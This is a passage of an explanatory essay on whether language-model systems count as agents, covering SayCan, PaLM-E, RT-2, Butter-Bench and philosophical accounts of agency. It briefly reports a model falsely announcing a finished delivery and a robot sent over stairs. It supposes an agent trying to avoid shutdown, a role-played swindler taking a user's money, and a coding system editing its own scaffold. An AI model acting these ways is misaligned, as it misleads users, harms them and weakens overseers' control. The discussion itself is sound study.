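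If someone asks a language model for help with a spilled drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner that the robot doesn't have. SayCan therefore doesn't let the model write freely. The software gets the model's probability for each skill description as the next step in a text that starts with the user's request. It then calculates

score = p(description | request and steps so far) × p(success | current situation)

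The robot performs the skill with the highest score, the software adds the skill's description to the text, and the process repeats until "done" has the highest score. The score is a product because a skill makes progress only if it is the right one to use and it succeeds.

Suppose the user wants something to wipe up the spill, and the robot is not yet near a sponge. The language model's scores below and the 0.9 for finding a sponge are invented. For picking things up, Ahn and colleagues trained a network that estimates a value v, which they convert to a probability with (v − 0.2)/0.3, cut off at 0 and 1. If v is 0.23 here, the probability is 0.1. They fixed the probability at 1.0 for putting something down and at 0.1 for finishing.

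| Skill | Language model's score | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Put down the sponge | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| Done | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The language model alone would have chosen to pick up a sponge that is out of reach. When it chooses by the product, the robot goes to find a sponge first. Once it gets there, v might rise to 0.47, which would make the estimate for picking up the sponge 0.9, and the robot will probably choose that skill next. The estimate for putting down the sponge is 1.0 even when the gripper is empty, because Ahn and colleagues rely on the language model to put the steps in a sensible order.

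They tested SayCan with the language model PaLM on 101 requests. In a mock kitchen, it chose a correct plan for 84% of them and carried out 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the success estimate, correct plans in the mock kitchen fell to 67%. The drop was largest on 11 requests that tested whether the system took account of the current situation, such as a request to put a can on the counter when the robot had already done part of the job. Correct plans for these fell from seven (64%) to two (18%).

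The language model was just as necessary. When the researchers replaced it with a program that matched each request to the most similar known command, the robot completed only 9% of the requests, and each one it completed needed just one skill.

SayCan's language model receives only the request and the list of steps chosen so far, with no camera images. If the gripper drops the sponge, the sponge is still listed as picked up. The cameras affect the robot's choice only through the success estimates. The robot perceives the kitchen, but its language model has less information about the results of its choices than a chatbot does when its user reports that the tap still drips.

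### Putting images into the context

In *PaLM-E*, Driess, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave a language model camera images as well as text. A language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. PaLM-E uses a second network to turn an image into vectors of the same length, which go into the context among the words. The largest version had 562 billion weights.

A language model that controls a robot still outputs text. PaLM-E produces an instruction for the next step, and a separate program turns it into movement. In one experiment with blocks on a table, PaLM-E gave an instruction once a second and the other program sent five movement commands a second. Because the model receives a new image after each step, it can change its plan if a step fails or someone moves a block.

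Driess and colleagues also tested whether training on data from other sources helps a model plan for a particular robot. They used two tasks that involved planning how to grasp and stack objects, with only 320 training examples per task. A model trained on data from that robot alone planned correctly 31% and 33% of the time. When they added data from other robots and a large amount of general text and images, the figures rose to 74% and 75%. Less than a tenth of this mixture came from robots. SayCan's method scored 39% and 33% on the same tasks, even with perfect information about which skills were possible at each moment.

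### Motor commands as tokens

RT-2 removes the separate program that turns words into movement. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, started with models that answer questions about images and trained them to answer a question about what the robot should do with a string of eight numbers. One example begins with the instruction "I'm hungry". The model first writes a plan to pick up a chocolate bar, and then this command:

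1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255

The first number indicates whether the task is over. The next three set how far the robot's hand moves in each of three directions, the three after that set how far it rotates, and the last sets how far the gripper opens. Each number except the first is one of 256 equal steps across the range of that movement. If the hand could move up to 10 cm either way in one command (an invented range), each step would be about 0.8 mm. The numbers 128, 124 and 136 would then mean almost no movement in the first direction, about 3 mm backwards in the second and 7 mm forwards in the third.

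RT-2 therefore has a finite set of possible commands, 2 × 256⁷ or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. In one of the two models that Brohan and colleagues adapted, every whole number up to 1,000 already had its own token, so the token for "128" can be part of an arithmetic answer or part of a movement command. As with a tool call, the software that receives the token determines what it does. During robot tasks, that software also restricts sampling to tokens that form a valid command.

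The researchers trained RT-2 on demonstrations from 13 robots, collected over 17 months in an office kitchen, and on images and text from the web. They compared it with RT-1, a much smaller model trained on the same robot data but not the web data. The table shows the percentage of successful trials for the largest version of RT-2.

| Kind of task | RT-1 | RT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions from the robot training data | 92 | 91 |
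| New objects, backgrounds and rooms | 32 | 62 |
| Instructions that need knowledge missing from the robot data | 17 | 60 |

The last row includes instructions such as moving a banana near "the sum of two plus one" or a can to the person with glasses. To measure how much the earlier training on text and images contributed, Brohan and colleagues also trained a smaller version from scratch. It succeeded in 9% of trials with new objects, backgrounds and rooms, while a version of the same size that started from the pretrained model succeeded in 44%.

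RT-2 could work out which object an unfamiliar instruction referred to, then pick it up or push it using movements from the demonstrations. It did not learn any new movements from the web, and it performed poorly at wiping with a towel or grasping something by its handle.

The largest version was also slow. It ran in the cloud and produced between one and three commands a second, so a can rolling along a counter at 30 cm a second would travel 10 to 30 cm between commands. Such delays matter less for a chatbot, because its user can wait for a reply.

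### Planners with separate executors

Later systems often combine the two designs. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement used by Google DeepMind and the robotics company Figure. A language model, the "orchestrator", plans, reasons and deals with people. An "executor", a model of the same general kind as RT-2, produces the detailed movements. Google DeepMind introduced its robot models in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), then the two-part system in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025). The survey *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2025) also lists a Gemini version that runs on the robot's own hardware to reduce delay and can control two arms or a humanoid robot.

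Figure's orchestrator has only 7 billion weights. Sharrock and colleagues think small models are enough for now because demonstrations such as folding clothes depend mostly on the executor. They expect the orchestrator to matter more as executors improve.

Some newer executors don't write their commands as tokens. SmolVLA, a small model listed in the survey, instead uses flow matching to generate short sequences of continuous movements. Such a model still receives images and instructions and controls motors, so the definition applies to it in the same way.

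| System | What the language model receives | What it produces | What moves the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SayCan | The request and earlier steps, as text | A score for each skill | Ready-made skills |
| PaLM-E | Images and text | The next step in words | Separate control programs |
| RT-2 | An image and an instruction | Movement commands as tokens | The motors, after conversion |
| Butter-Bench robot | Photos, maps and messages | Tool calls such as "drive" | The robot's navigation software |

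### Language models and people with the same robot

Butter-Bench tests the orchestrator alone. Sharrock and colleagues at the company Andon Labs used a wheeled robot with a camera, a laser distance sensor and a tray, but no arms. The robot is simple enough not to need an executor. The language model worked in the same loop of thought, action and observation as the coding system. Its tools let it drive, turn, take photos, read a map, wait, return to the charger and exchange messages with people.

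The main task was to "pass the butter" in an office, and five smaller tasks tested parts of it. Six models attempted each task five times. Three people, who didn't know the tasks or the layout in advance, controlled the same robot through a web page, using the same tools as the models. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
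| Find the delivered packages | 100 | 63 | 100 |
| Work out which package holds butter | 80 | 43 | 100 |
| Notice that the recipient has left their desk | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20 | 10 | 67 |
| Reach the kitchen in short stages | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40 | 27 | 100 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest overall among the models, at 40%, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 at 37% and GPT-5 at 30%. People averaged 95%. The samples were small. Even the people sometimes failed to wait for the recipient, which Sharrock and colleagues take as a sign that the messaging system was awkward. These models date from 2025, so their scores aren't a good guide to what current models can do.

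Some of the failures came from acting too early. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later. Other failures came from poor spatial reasoning. In the kitchen task, the robot could travel at most 4 metres at a time, and the models kept choosing points on a straight line to the kitchen, even when a wall was in the way. Claude had the best score on that task, 60%, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed it to luck, because failed attempts had let the robot drift round a corner.

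Gathering information was also harder than for a text-only system. A coding system can reread a file without changing anything. Claude had already suspected the right bag when it turned the robot for a better view of the packages. It turned too far, turned back twice and then reported that it was lost. In another incident, a model drove the robot closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning, and the robot went over the edge.

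The model tried to drive the robot down the stairs. The researchers fixed this by adding a sentence to the model's instructions saying that the robot had wheels, but nobody can list every physical limit of a more complex robot. The robot lacked autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense because people had to tell it its limits.

### Does a physical environment change the classification?

A text-only chatbot already meets the textbook's definition of an agent, so adding physical sensors doesn't change whether a system is one. The sensors do change the system's environment and what it can learn about that environment. A chatbot can learn about a room from a user's description, while a robot can photograph it. The robot also has to deal with continuous positions, slippery objects and people who walk away from their desks.

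Russell and Norvig defend programs that have only a keyboard and a screen by saying that the complexity of the task matters more than whether the environment is "real". Comparing RT-2 with the coding system supports their view. Many of RT-2's tasks consist of picking up one object in a real kitchen and putting it near another, while the coding system, which works only on files, has to trace how a change in one file causes a failure elsewhere.

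In robotics, "embodied" doesn't always imply a physical body. The 2023 survey *Foundation Models in Robotics* describes an embodied agent as an AI system that interacts with "a virtual or physical world". This would include an AI system playing a text game set in a simulated house.

A physical environment can still matter a great deal for safety, because software can't undo a robot's fall down the stairs the way it can sometimes undo an edit to a file. Sharrock and colleagues similarly say that developers would find it hard to contain dangerous actions in the physical world the way they isolate software during tests.

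### Does meaning depend on bodily interaction?

Some people who accept all this still think a body affects whether a model means anything by its words. They argue that words such as "heavy", "slippery" and "within reach" get their meaning partly from lifting, dropping and reaching for things. A model trained only on text has learned how people use these words together, but it has never connected them with the things they describe. On this view, a text-only chatbot produces sentences about sponges without meaning anything by "sponge". The view is close to the tradition that Barandiaran and Almendros draw on.

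Robotics researchers often point out limits of text-only models without claiming that the models' words are meaningless. Ahn and colleagues write that language models "lack real-world experience" and don't observe the physical consequences of what they write. Driess and colleagues wanted to connect "words and percepts" because text alone isn't enough for many practical tasks.

SayCan's results support the modest claim. The system needed the success estimate because the request didn't include information about what the robot could do at that moment. A person planning by telephone, without seeing the kitchen, would lack the same information but could still know what a sponge is.

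Experiments with the board game Othello count against the strongest version of the bodily view. Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (2024) discusses a small model trained only on written lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers found a representation of the board's current state inside the network. When they altered it, the model's next moves changed to fit the altered board, so the model was using the representation even though it had never seen or touched a board. Millière and Buckner call this tentative evidence from a toy domain and warn that it may not carry over to language models and the real world. Someone who thinks meaning needs a body could also reply that representing a board is not the same as meaning something by "board".

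RT-2's results partly support both sides. Its training on text and images helped it find the right object for words that never appeared in the robot data, which is hard to explain if those words had no connection with objects before the model controlled a robot. But it learned its movements only from the robot data. So experience of acting seems to matter more for knowing how to wipe a table than for knowing what a table is.

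The Butter-Bench comparison is harder to interpret. The people had the same cameras, map and controls as the models and did far better, so the difference can't come from the robot's sensors. They may have done better because they had spent their lives moving around rooms and waiting for other people, as the bodily view would suggest, or because they were better at reading maps and pictures. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained to reason about physical settings, scored 27%, below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that this kind of training doesn't improve practical intelligence much. But the two models may differ in other ways, since they note that Google did not specify which Gemini model it had built the robot version on, and its speed was closer to that of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

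If the bodily view is right, we have a reason to deny that a chatbot understands what it writes. The chatbot would still be an agent by the textbook's definition, which doesn't require understanding.

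## Which part of the system is the agent?

Russell and Norvig give the formula agent = architecture + program. By this formula, a trained network is at most a program, and the agent is the network together with the software and machines that connect it to the world. A program has no sensors or actuators of its own. A file of weights on a disk can't receive a message, just as the vacuum cleaner's three lines of code can't pick up dirt. This reading works in most cases, but it leaves open how many agents there are and where each one ends.

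### The network as agent program

In a chat service, the architecture is the processors that run the network and the software that carries text between the network and the user. The architecture need not be special, since *Intelligent Agents* says it can be an ordinary PC.

The network isn't quite a complete agent program either, because other software picks each token and stores the earlier percepts. The scaffold therefore does part of the program's work as well as part of the architecture's.

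Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, also separates language models from the systems built around them, and warns that we easily take those systems to be more human-like than they are. By the textbook's formula, "the model sent an email" is convenient shorthand for saying that a larger system containing the model sent it.

### Shared, swapped and combined models

A thousand robot vacuum cleaners with the same three-line program are a thousand agents, because each has its own architecture. Chatbots are harder to count because the same processors can handle many conversations at once. It works better to count percept histories. Let h₁ and h₂ be the histories of two conversations. We could treat the service as one agent that receives both histories and returns both replies:

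F(h₁, h₂) = (f(h₁), f(h₂))

But neither reply depends on the other user's messages, so describing the system as two agents, each with the function f, gives exactly the same predictions as describing it as one. If the software shares saved notes between one user's conversations, the function no longer splits this way, and it makes more sense to treat those conversations as episodes in one agent's history.

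A scaffold can also swap models during a conversation. Suppose a small model suggests a cake, and the scaffold passes the transcript to a larger model to adjust the recipe for a different tin. The larger model can take account of a nut allergy that the user mentioned to the small one. If the network were the agent, one agent would have stopped and another started. If the agent includes the scaffold, its program has two networks and a rule for choosing between them, and the whole still has one agent function.

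Philosophers disagree about whether anything with a mind could persist through such a swap. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, use "characters" for the person-like things that language models simulate. They report the philosopher Jonathan Birch's argument that several models may contribute to a character in a single conversation, so no continuous entity with a mind can be that character. They reject his conclusion that characters are only projections in the user's mind. This dispute doesn't affect the textbook's definition, which requires neither a mind nor psychological continuity.

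Several models can also work together, for example when one writes code and another checks it. Each model is then part of an agent whose environment includes the other, and the whole arrangement is also an agent, whose environment is the user and the project's files. The definition allows agents to contain other agents. If the designer scores the coder by how often its work passes and the checker by how many errors it finds, the arrangement is partly competitive in the textbook's terms, like two taxis competing for the same parking space.

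### Four boundaries around one conversation

Suppose a user writes, "If it's raining in Leeds, tell my running group to meet at the gym." The model calls a weather tool, which returns "light rain". It then calls an email tool, which returns "sent", and it tells the user what it has done. We can draw the agent's boundary in at least four places:

| Boundary | Percepts | Actions | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
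| The network | The tokens in the context | Probabilities for the next token | The scaffold and everything beyond it |
| The network with its scaffold | The user's message, "light rain", "sent" | The weather request, the email, the reply | The user, the weather service, the mail server, the group |
| The character, a helpful assistant | The request and the weather, as the text presents them | Checking the weather, telling the group, answering | The user and the world that the text describes |
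| The company's whole service | All users' messages, tool results, complaints and payments | All replies and tool calls, and changes to the models | Users, other companies and the rest of the world |

The number of actions depends on the agent's boundary. If, for example, the weather call takes 10 tokens, the email 40 and the reply 15, the network acts 65 times, once per token, while the network with its scaffold acts three times. The character also acts three times, but it has no particular hardware of its own. The company acts continually, and it includes people.

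The choice of boundary also changes where a fault lies. Suppose the scaffold drops the group's address, so the email never arrives. If the agent is only the network, it did everything right and something in its environment failed, but if the agent includes the scaffold, it has a broken actuator. The choice of boundary doesn't determine who should be held responsible for the failure.

Even the best action can depend on where one draws the agent's boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) discusses a result by the computer scientist Nan Jiang about learning programs that use neural networks. Quantities such as the optimal policy can change depending on whether the boundary includes the random number generator and the entire network, or only the network's last few layers.

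For example, suppose a network assigns probability 0.7 to a correct one-token answer, worth 1 point, and 0.3 to a wrong one, worth 0. Sampling software that always picks the more probable token scores 1, while software that picks randomly according to the probabilities scores 0.7 on average. If the sampling software is outside the agent, the agent's action is the set of probabilities, and a setting in its environment determines whether giving the correct answer a probability of 0.7 scores as well as giving it a probability of 1. If the software is part of the agent, the action is the answer itself, and only the correct answer is optimal.

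### Does the network only simulate agents?

One influential view puts the agent at the third boundary, around the character. In *Simulators*, janus (2022) argues that a network trained to predict text is a simulator, and that any goals belong to the characters in its output, called "simulacra". The network simulates in the sense that it extends the text step by step using a learned rule, much as the laws of physics carry a physical system forward. On this view, a mistaken belief in generated text belongs to the character and not to the network, just as a wrong exam answer is the student's mistake and not an error in the laws of physics.

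The main argument is that one network can produce characters with incompatible goals, even in the same scene. A hero and a villain may each plan cleverly, and both disappear when the story moves on. The network is not directed toward either character's goal, so no single goal describes it well. janus notes that with systems trained by trial and error from rewards, people could usually treat the learned policy and the agent as the same thing. In a network trained on prediction, the two are separate. *Simulators* quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who suggested soon after the release of GPT-3 that it might be an "engine" that can drive many agents.

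janus argues against treating the network as an agent whose single goal is to predict text or play roles. janus expects such an agent to try to make text easier to predict, improve its own predictions and avoid being shut down. Training on prediction gives the network no reason to do these things, because its output during training never affects the text it has to predict.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) develops the idea with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then asks yes-or-no questions about it. Suppose a violin and a cello both fit the answers so far. When the user gives up, the chatbot may name the violin, but if the user regenerates the reply, it may name the cello. It had never settled on an object, though it could have by writing one down in hidden notes. Shanahan and colleagues think that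 a chatbot's character is similarly unsettled at first and becomes more definite as the conversation continues. If so, the third boundary is blurred, because early in a conversation the text fits many characters.

They define the simulator as the base model (a network trained only to predict text) together with the sampling software and a user interface. They say it has no agency of its own, "not even in a degraded sense". But the interface gives the simulator sensors and actuators, so it meets the textbook's definition of an agent. This doesn't contradict their claim about agency. In a footnote they cite Russell and Norvig for the use of "agent" in AI, and in the main text they say a dialogue agent acts but "doesn't act *for itself*".

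The simulator view fits base models best. Chatbots are trained further on raters' preferences, and in that training their output has consequences, which weakens janus's argument that the network has no reason to form goals. This training can also make a chatbot produce much the same character in every conversation. Shanahan and colleagues say it's unclear how well their account applies to such models, and that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down.

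Tools make the distinction less important in practice. If a chatbot playing a swindler persuades a user to send money to a real account, the user loses that money. Shanahan and colleagues accept that the difference between acting for oneself and playing a character who does "starts to look a little moot" once role-play has real effects.

### Evidence that models represent an author's goals

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) makes a more testable version of the claim. He argues that language models sometimes form partial, approximate representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote a text, and that these representations affect what the models generate next.

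Andreas first tested this on an invented encyclopedia. One kind of author wrote statements from a set A, a second kind from a set B, and a third kind from both, even when the statements contradicted each other. Each article had ten statements and one author. He trained a small network on 10,000 articles without information about who wrote them. Of the articles it then produced, 31% fitted an A author, 33% fitted a B author, and the rest fitted only an author who believed both sets.

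To produce such articles, the network had to keep track of the author. Andreas found that a simple formula could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. This is probably about as good as possible. If each token is one statement and the sets are equally large and don't overlap, an author who uses both has a 1 in 16 chance of writing five statements from the same set. Even a perfect reader would mistake that author for an A or B author, and so would be wrong about 1/3 × 1/16, or 2%, of the time.

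When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it produced A-type text 89% of the time, so the representation influenced the output. But he says the network as a whole is "clearly not" an agent with something to communicate, because its articles contradict one another.

He also reviews experiments with more realistic text:

- A network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews, without their star ratings, developed a single unit whose value predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. When researchers fixed that unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews.
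- Other researchers altered a model's internal representation of a laboratory beaker from full to empty. The model then never produced an instruction to pour the beaker out.
- On questions that people on the internet often answer wrongly, a model answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt. With a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", it did so 58% of the time, and with examples of conspiracy theories, less than 20%.

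The beaker experiment is stronger evidence than the Professor Smith prompt, because the researchers changed the model's internal state directly. The prompt experiment only shows that a description of an author changes the model's answers. Andreas acknowledges that these studies found narrow representations useful for particular tasks, and that a purely syntactic explanation of the beaker result remains possible.

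Representing someone's goal is also different from having it. A taxi's program may represent another driver's goal of turning left without having that goal itself. The difference is harder to draw for a chatbot if a representation of "an assistant that gives honest answers" influences everything it writes, in every conversation, because that representation would do much of what a goal does in an agent.

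### What users are talking to

A person who asks a chatbot for advice is presumably addressing something, but it isn't obvious what. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) discusses Chalmers's answer, which compares four candidates: the model, the hardware running it, a virtual instance of the model, and a thread.

The model and the hardware are both poor candidates for the agent. The same model serves everyone, but if one user mentions a nut allergy, other users' chatbots don't receive that information. Different machines may produce successive replies in the same conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, concludes that users talk to virtual entities tied to threads of memory within conversations. He calls them "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" so that he can describe their behaviour without deciding whether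 they have real beliefs and desires.

*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, a discussion of his argument, compares such an entity to an online shopping cart. Computers in many places may store and update the cart, but the shopper can still add items and find them there later. The cart is real even though it isn't a particular machine. Chalmers also draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which each employee has one set of memories at work and a separate one at home, much as one model has many separate conversations.

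Of the options in the table, Chalmers's answer is closest to the network with its scaffold, counted separately for each conversation. Counting agents by their percept histories gives the same result. If memory is what makes a thread continuous, a thread could also survive a change of model, provided the scaffold passes the transcript to the new one. The replies might change noticeably, though.

Congdon objects that Chalmers concentrates on how the systems work and leaves out phenomenology, the study of experience. The omission is serious if the question is whether a user is talking to someone, but it matters much less for identifying the agent's percepts and actions, which only requires knowing where text enters and leaves the system.

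### Does the boundary depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. To have agency, a system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each requirement depends on a choice the observer makes.

The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick to show how the boundary between an agent and its environment can move. Depending on the activity, the stick may be part of the person who perceives and acts, or one more object in the environment. The scaffold around a language model is similar. It's part of the agent for someone who wants to know why an email went to the wrong address, but part of the environment for a researcher who compares two networks in the same scaffold.

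Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes in the model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their test. Whether it has a goal depends on a rule for excluding trivial goals. Without one, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that setting as its goal. Whether it adapts depends on what counts as a change in behaviour, which was also the difficulty with the chatbot and the backwards valve.

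The boundary is the weakest part of their case. They acknowledge that a critic could reply that a new boundary picks out a different system, so it's no surprise that the answer changes. The network alone and the network with its scaffold are different systems, and one can have sensors while the other doesn't. They respond that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone, but they give no formal proof and leave open how an observer should choose among the possible frames.

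Abel and colleagues also call these choices "arbitrary", which seems too strong for language models. Some boundaries suit a given question better than others, and whether two conversations share notes or the scaffold can send email doesn't depend on the observer. Russell and Norvig already leave the choice of boundary to the observer when they write "can be viewed as", and Abel and colleagues make explicit how much that choice can affect the result.

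### Agents inside their environments

Drawing any of the four boundaries means assuming that the agent is separate from its environment and connected to it by fixed channels. Demski and Garrabrant (2018), in *Embedded Agents*, illustrate this with Alexei, who is playing a video game from outside it and affects it only through the controls. *Embedded Agency* (2019), from the same project, calls such agents "dualistic" and contrasts Alexei with Emmy, who is part of the world she acts on. Emmy is smaller than her environment, is made of the same kind of parts, and has no well-defined input and output channels.

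A coding system can be in Emmy's position. Suppose its scaffold is a program on the computer where it works, and a settings file determines how many old messages stay in the context. The system can read and edit this file like any other part of its environment. But an edit also changes the system's own memory, because the scaffold then gives the network a different context. If the system installs a new tool, it changes its set of possible actions, which is fixed in the agent function f : P∗ → A.

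Another problem is that a large enough environment may contain copies of the agent, which *Embedded Agency* points out would destroy any well-defined channels. Suppose a model misses a certain kind of bug 20% of the time. Two independent reviewers with that error rate would both miss it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. Two copies of the model that receive the same input and always pick the most probable token will produce the same output, although no actuator connects them, so both will miss the bug 20% of the time.

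An earlier paper, *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), explains why this makes rational choice harder to define. An agent inside its environment can view its action as an output it selects or as a consequence of facts about the environment, including facts about itself that it can't access. For a language model, those facts include its weights, which may be stored in the same building as the files it edits but don't appear in its context. A dualistic agent in a known environment only has to calculate the expected result of each action, while an embedded agent also has to work out what its choice implies about those hidden facts and about any copies of itself.

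Demski and Garrabrant criticize the theory of rational agents, so their argument doesn't rule out that a system that can edit its own scaffold is an agent. The textbook's split works well for a text-only chatbot, whose replies normally can't alter the software that runs it. The split is less accurate for systems that can alter more of their own machinery.

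## What more do philosophers require, and do language models have it?

Most philosophers think agency takes more than perceiving and acting. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) point out that an electric door and a person both interact with their environment, but only the person seems to have real control over how they do so. The door detects people and opens for them, so it meets Russell and Norvig's definition as easily as a chatbot does. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't settle whether anything is ever "up to" a chatbot.

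A few philosophers require little more than Russell and Norvig do. Luciano Floridi requires the ability to act without outside direction, and according to *Transforming Agency* he describes systems like ChatGPT as "agency without intelligence". Other philosophers require much more. On some of their accounts, systems with memory and tools have a stronger claim to agency than text-only chatbots, while other accounts exclude both, however capable they become.

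### Acting from beliefs and desires

On the standard philosophical account, which owes most to Donald Davidson, an action is something an agent does because of its beliefs and desires. For example, a woman performs an action when she opens a window because she wants fresh air and believes that this will let some in. A sneeze isn't an action, because none of her beliefs or desires explains it.

The belief and desire also have to cause the behaviour in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the man on the other end of his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. If this thought unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip, his belief and desire have caused the fall, but he didn't drop the man on purpose.

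Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some existing AI systems have beliefs and desires. Their larger question is whether life can go well or badly for such systems, but the claim about beliefs and desires bears directly on agency. They concentrate on "language agents", in which ordinary software lets a language model observe, remember and plan.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident starts with a paragraph about its job, relationships and goals. The software records each resident's observations as English sentences, retrieves the ones that seem relevant, and has a language model write a plan for the day. One resident, Isabella Rodriguez, started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited nine others, three of whom invited more, and she worked their suggestions into her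 plans.

Whether Isabella wants to hold a party depends on what wanting is. On one popular view, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and nearly everything Isabella does fits that pattern. Interpretationists such as Dennett attribute a desire when doing so explains the behaviour well. Attributing this desire does, because Isabella's many conversations have little in common apart from the party. Representationalists require an internal state that has the right content and causes the right behaviour. The sentence about the party in Isabella's memory file has a meaning and affects her plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that such a system's language of thought is English.

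They admit that a few theories give a different answer. On one, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to happen, so a system without conscious experience wants nothing. On another, beliefs and desires are whatever states play the roles that psychologists find in human minds, so a system built very differently from a human mind may not have them.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more doubtful about a language model by itself, because it isn't clear that its desires are stable enough for agency. A chatbot that helps one user lose weight and the next bake a walnut cake shows no desire for either outcome beyond the conversation. But their doubt is weaker for a chatbot trained to play much the same helpful assistant every time, since its desire to help could be stable.

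One objection is that a novelist could also give her characters beliefs and desires, work out what each would do, and write it down, yet nobody thinks the characters are agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that a marionette doesn't want anything, however lifelike its movements, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. They propose a general test, that something has no beliefs or desires of its own if someone else's thoughts about its actions explain those actions. They conclude that neither fictional characters nor companies really have beliefs. Companies fail the test because people carry out their actions with those actions in mind, as a lawyer does when filing the papers for Microsoft to sue Google.

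Smallville's residents may fail this test. The software repeatedly prompts a language model to predict what Isabella would do next, so if the model has thoughts about Isabella, she looks like its puppet. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can answer that the model is part of the agent, since they compare it to a person's cerebral cortex, and a person isn't a puppet of their own cortex. That answer works if the agent is the network together with its scaffold, but not if the agent is the character. Park and colleagues claim only that the residents are believable, like characters in an animated film.

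### Making and maintaining oneself

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde start from living things instead of beliefs. Their 2009 paper "Defining Agency" sets three conditions:

- individuality, meaning that the system marks itself off from its surroundings by its own activity;
- interactional asymmetry, meaning that the system, more than its environment, is the source of what passes between them;
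- normativity, meaning that the system regulates this exchange by norms or goals of its own.

A bacterium is the kind of case these philosophers have in mind. It builds and repairs its own membrane and spends energy to swim. It does well or badly depending on whether it reaches food, and no one has to set that standard for it, because it falls apart without food.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) summarizes their argument for individuality. If an outside agent had to draw the boundary between a system and its surroundings, something would have to draw that agent's boundary too, and so on without end, so at some point a system has to draw its own. This contradicts the view of Abel and colleagues that the observer chooses the boundary. It also implies that meeting Russell and Norvig's "can be viewed as" condition could never be enough to make a system an agent.

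Barandiaran and Almendros apply the conditions to language models in *Transforming Agency*. A language model fails individuality because its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. Developers set the weights, and a conversation doesn't change them. The model fails normativity because it generates no norms or goals of its own. It partly fails asymmetry because it acts only after someone sends a prompt. They call it an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks". They concede that philosophers who explain the mind as information processing could comfortably count language models as agents.

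They also look at what developers add to language models, including memory, planning, self-checking, tools and teams of models. They compare the resulting systems to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. At the time, they thought it was too early to say whether such systems could even behave as if they were agents, because small errors add up when the systems work without supervision. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others, all 35 steps of a task succeed only about half the time (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49). METR's later measurements remove much of that doubt about performance, at least for software tasks.

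But better performance doesn't satisfy the three conditions. Tools help most with asymmetry, since a coding system that works all night after one request starts nearly all its exchanges with the files. They help a little with individuality if the system can edit its own scaffold, although people still supply the machines, electricity and repairs. They barely help with normativity, because the user sets the task and the standards come from training.

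A critic can reply that nobody chooses their first norms. Evolution gave the bacterium its need for food, and parents and teachers give children most of their early standards. Defenders of the account have a good answer. The bacterium's need is its own because it dies if the need goes unmet, whereas nothing happens to the chatbot if the user's tap keeps dripping. The critic can then ask why survival should be the source of every norm, when people knowingly risk their lives for things they care about more.

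*A Matter of Time* (2026) classes the account with theories that explain agency by a system's ability to stabilize itself, and objects that such abilities are too common to be sufficient for agency. *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) argues that the three conditions still rely on notions such as perception, action and intentionality, which a more basic account should do without. Neither objection does much to show that language models are agents. Even if the conditions aren't sufficient, a system that fails them could still lack something necessary.

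### A history of one's own

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil want an account that includes people and cats without ruling out machines in advance, so they don't require life or consciousness. They separate two kinds of autonomy. A self-driving laboratory has the first kind, because it can propose hypotheses, run experiments and learn from the results for a long time without help, but people have prescribed what it does and how. An agent also has the second kind, which means its behaviour is "authentic" because it reflects what that individual has experienced and learned.

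Three factors have to influence what an agent does, and its actions have to change these factors in turn:

- its accessible history, which is what it has learned and achieved so far;
- its adaptive repertoire, which is the range of things it can do, and which it can extend;
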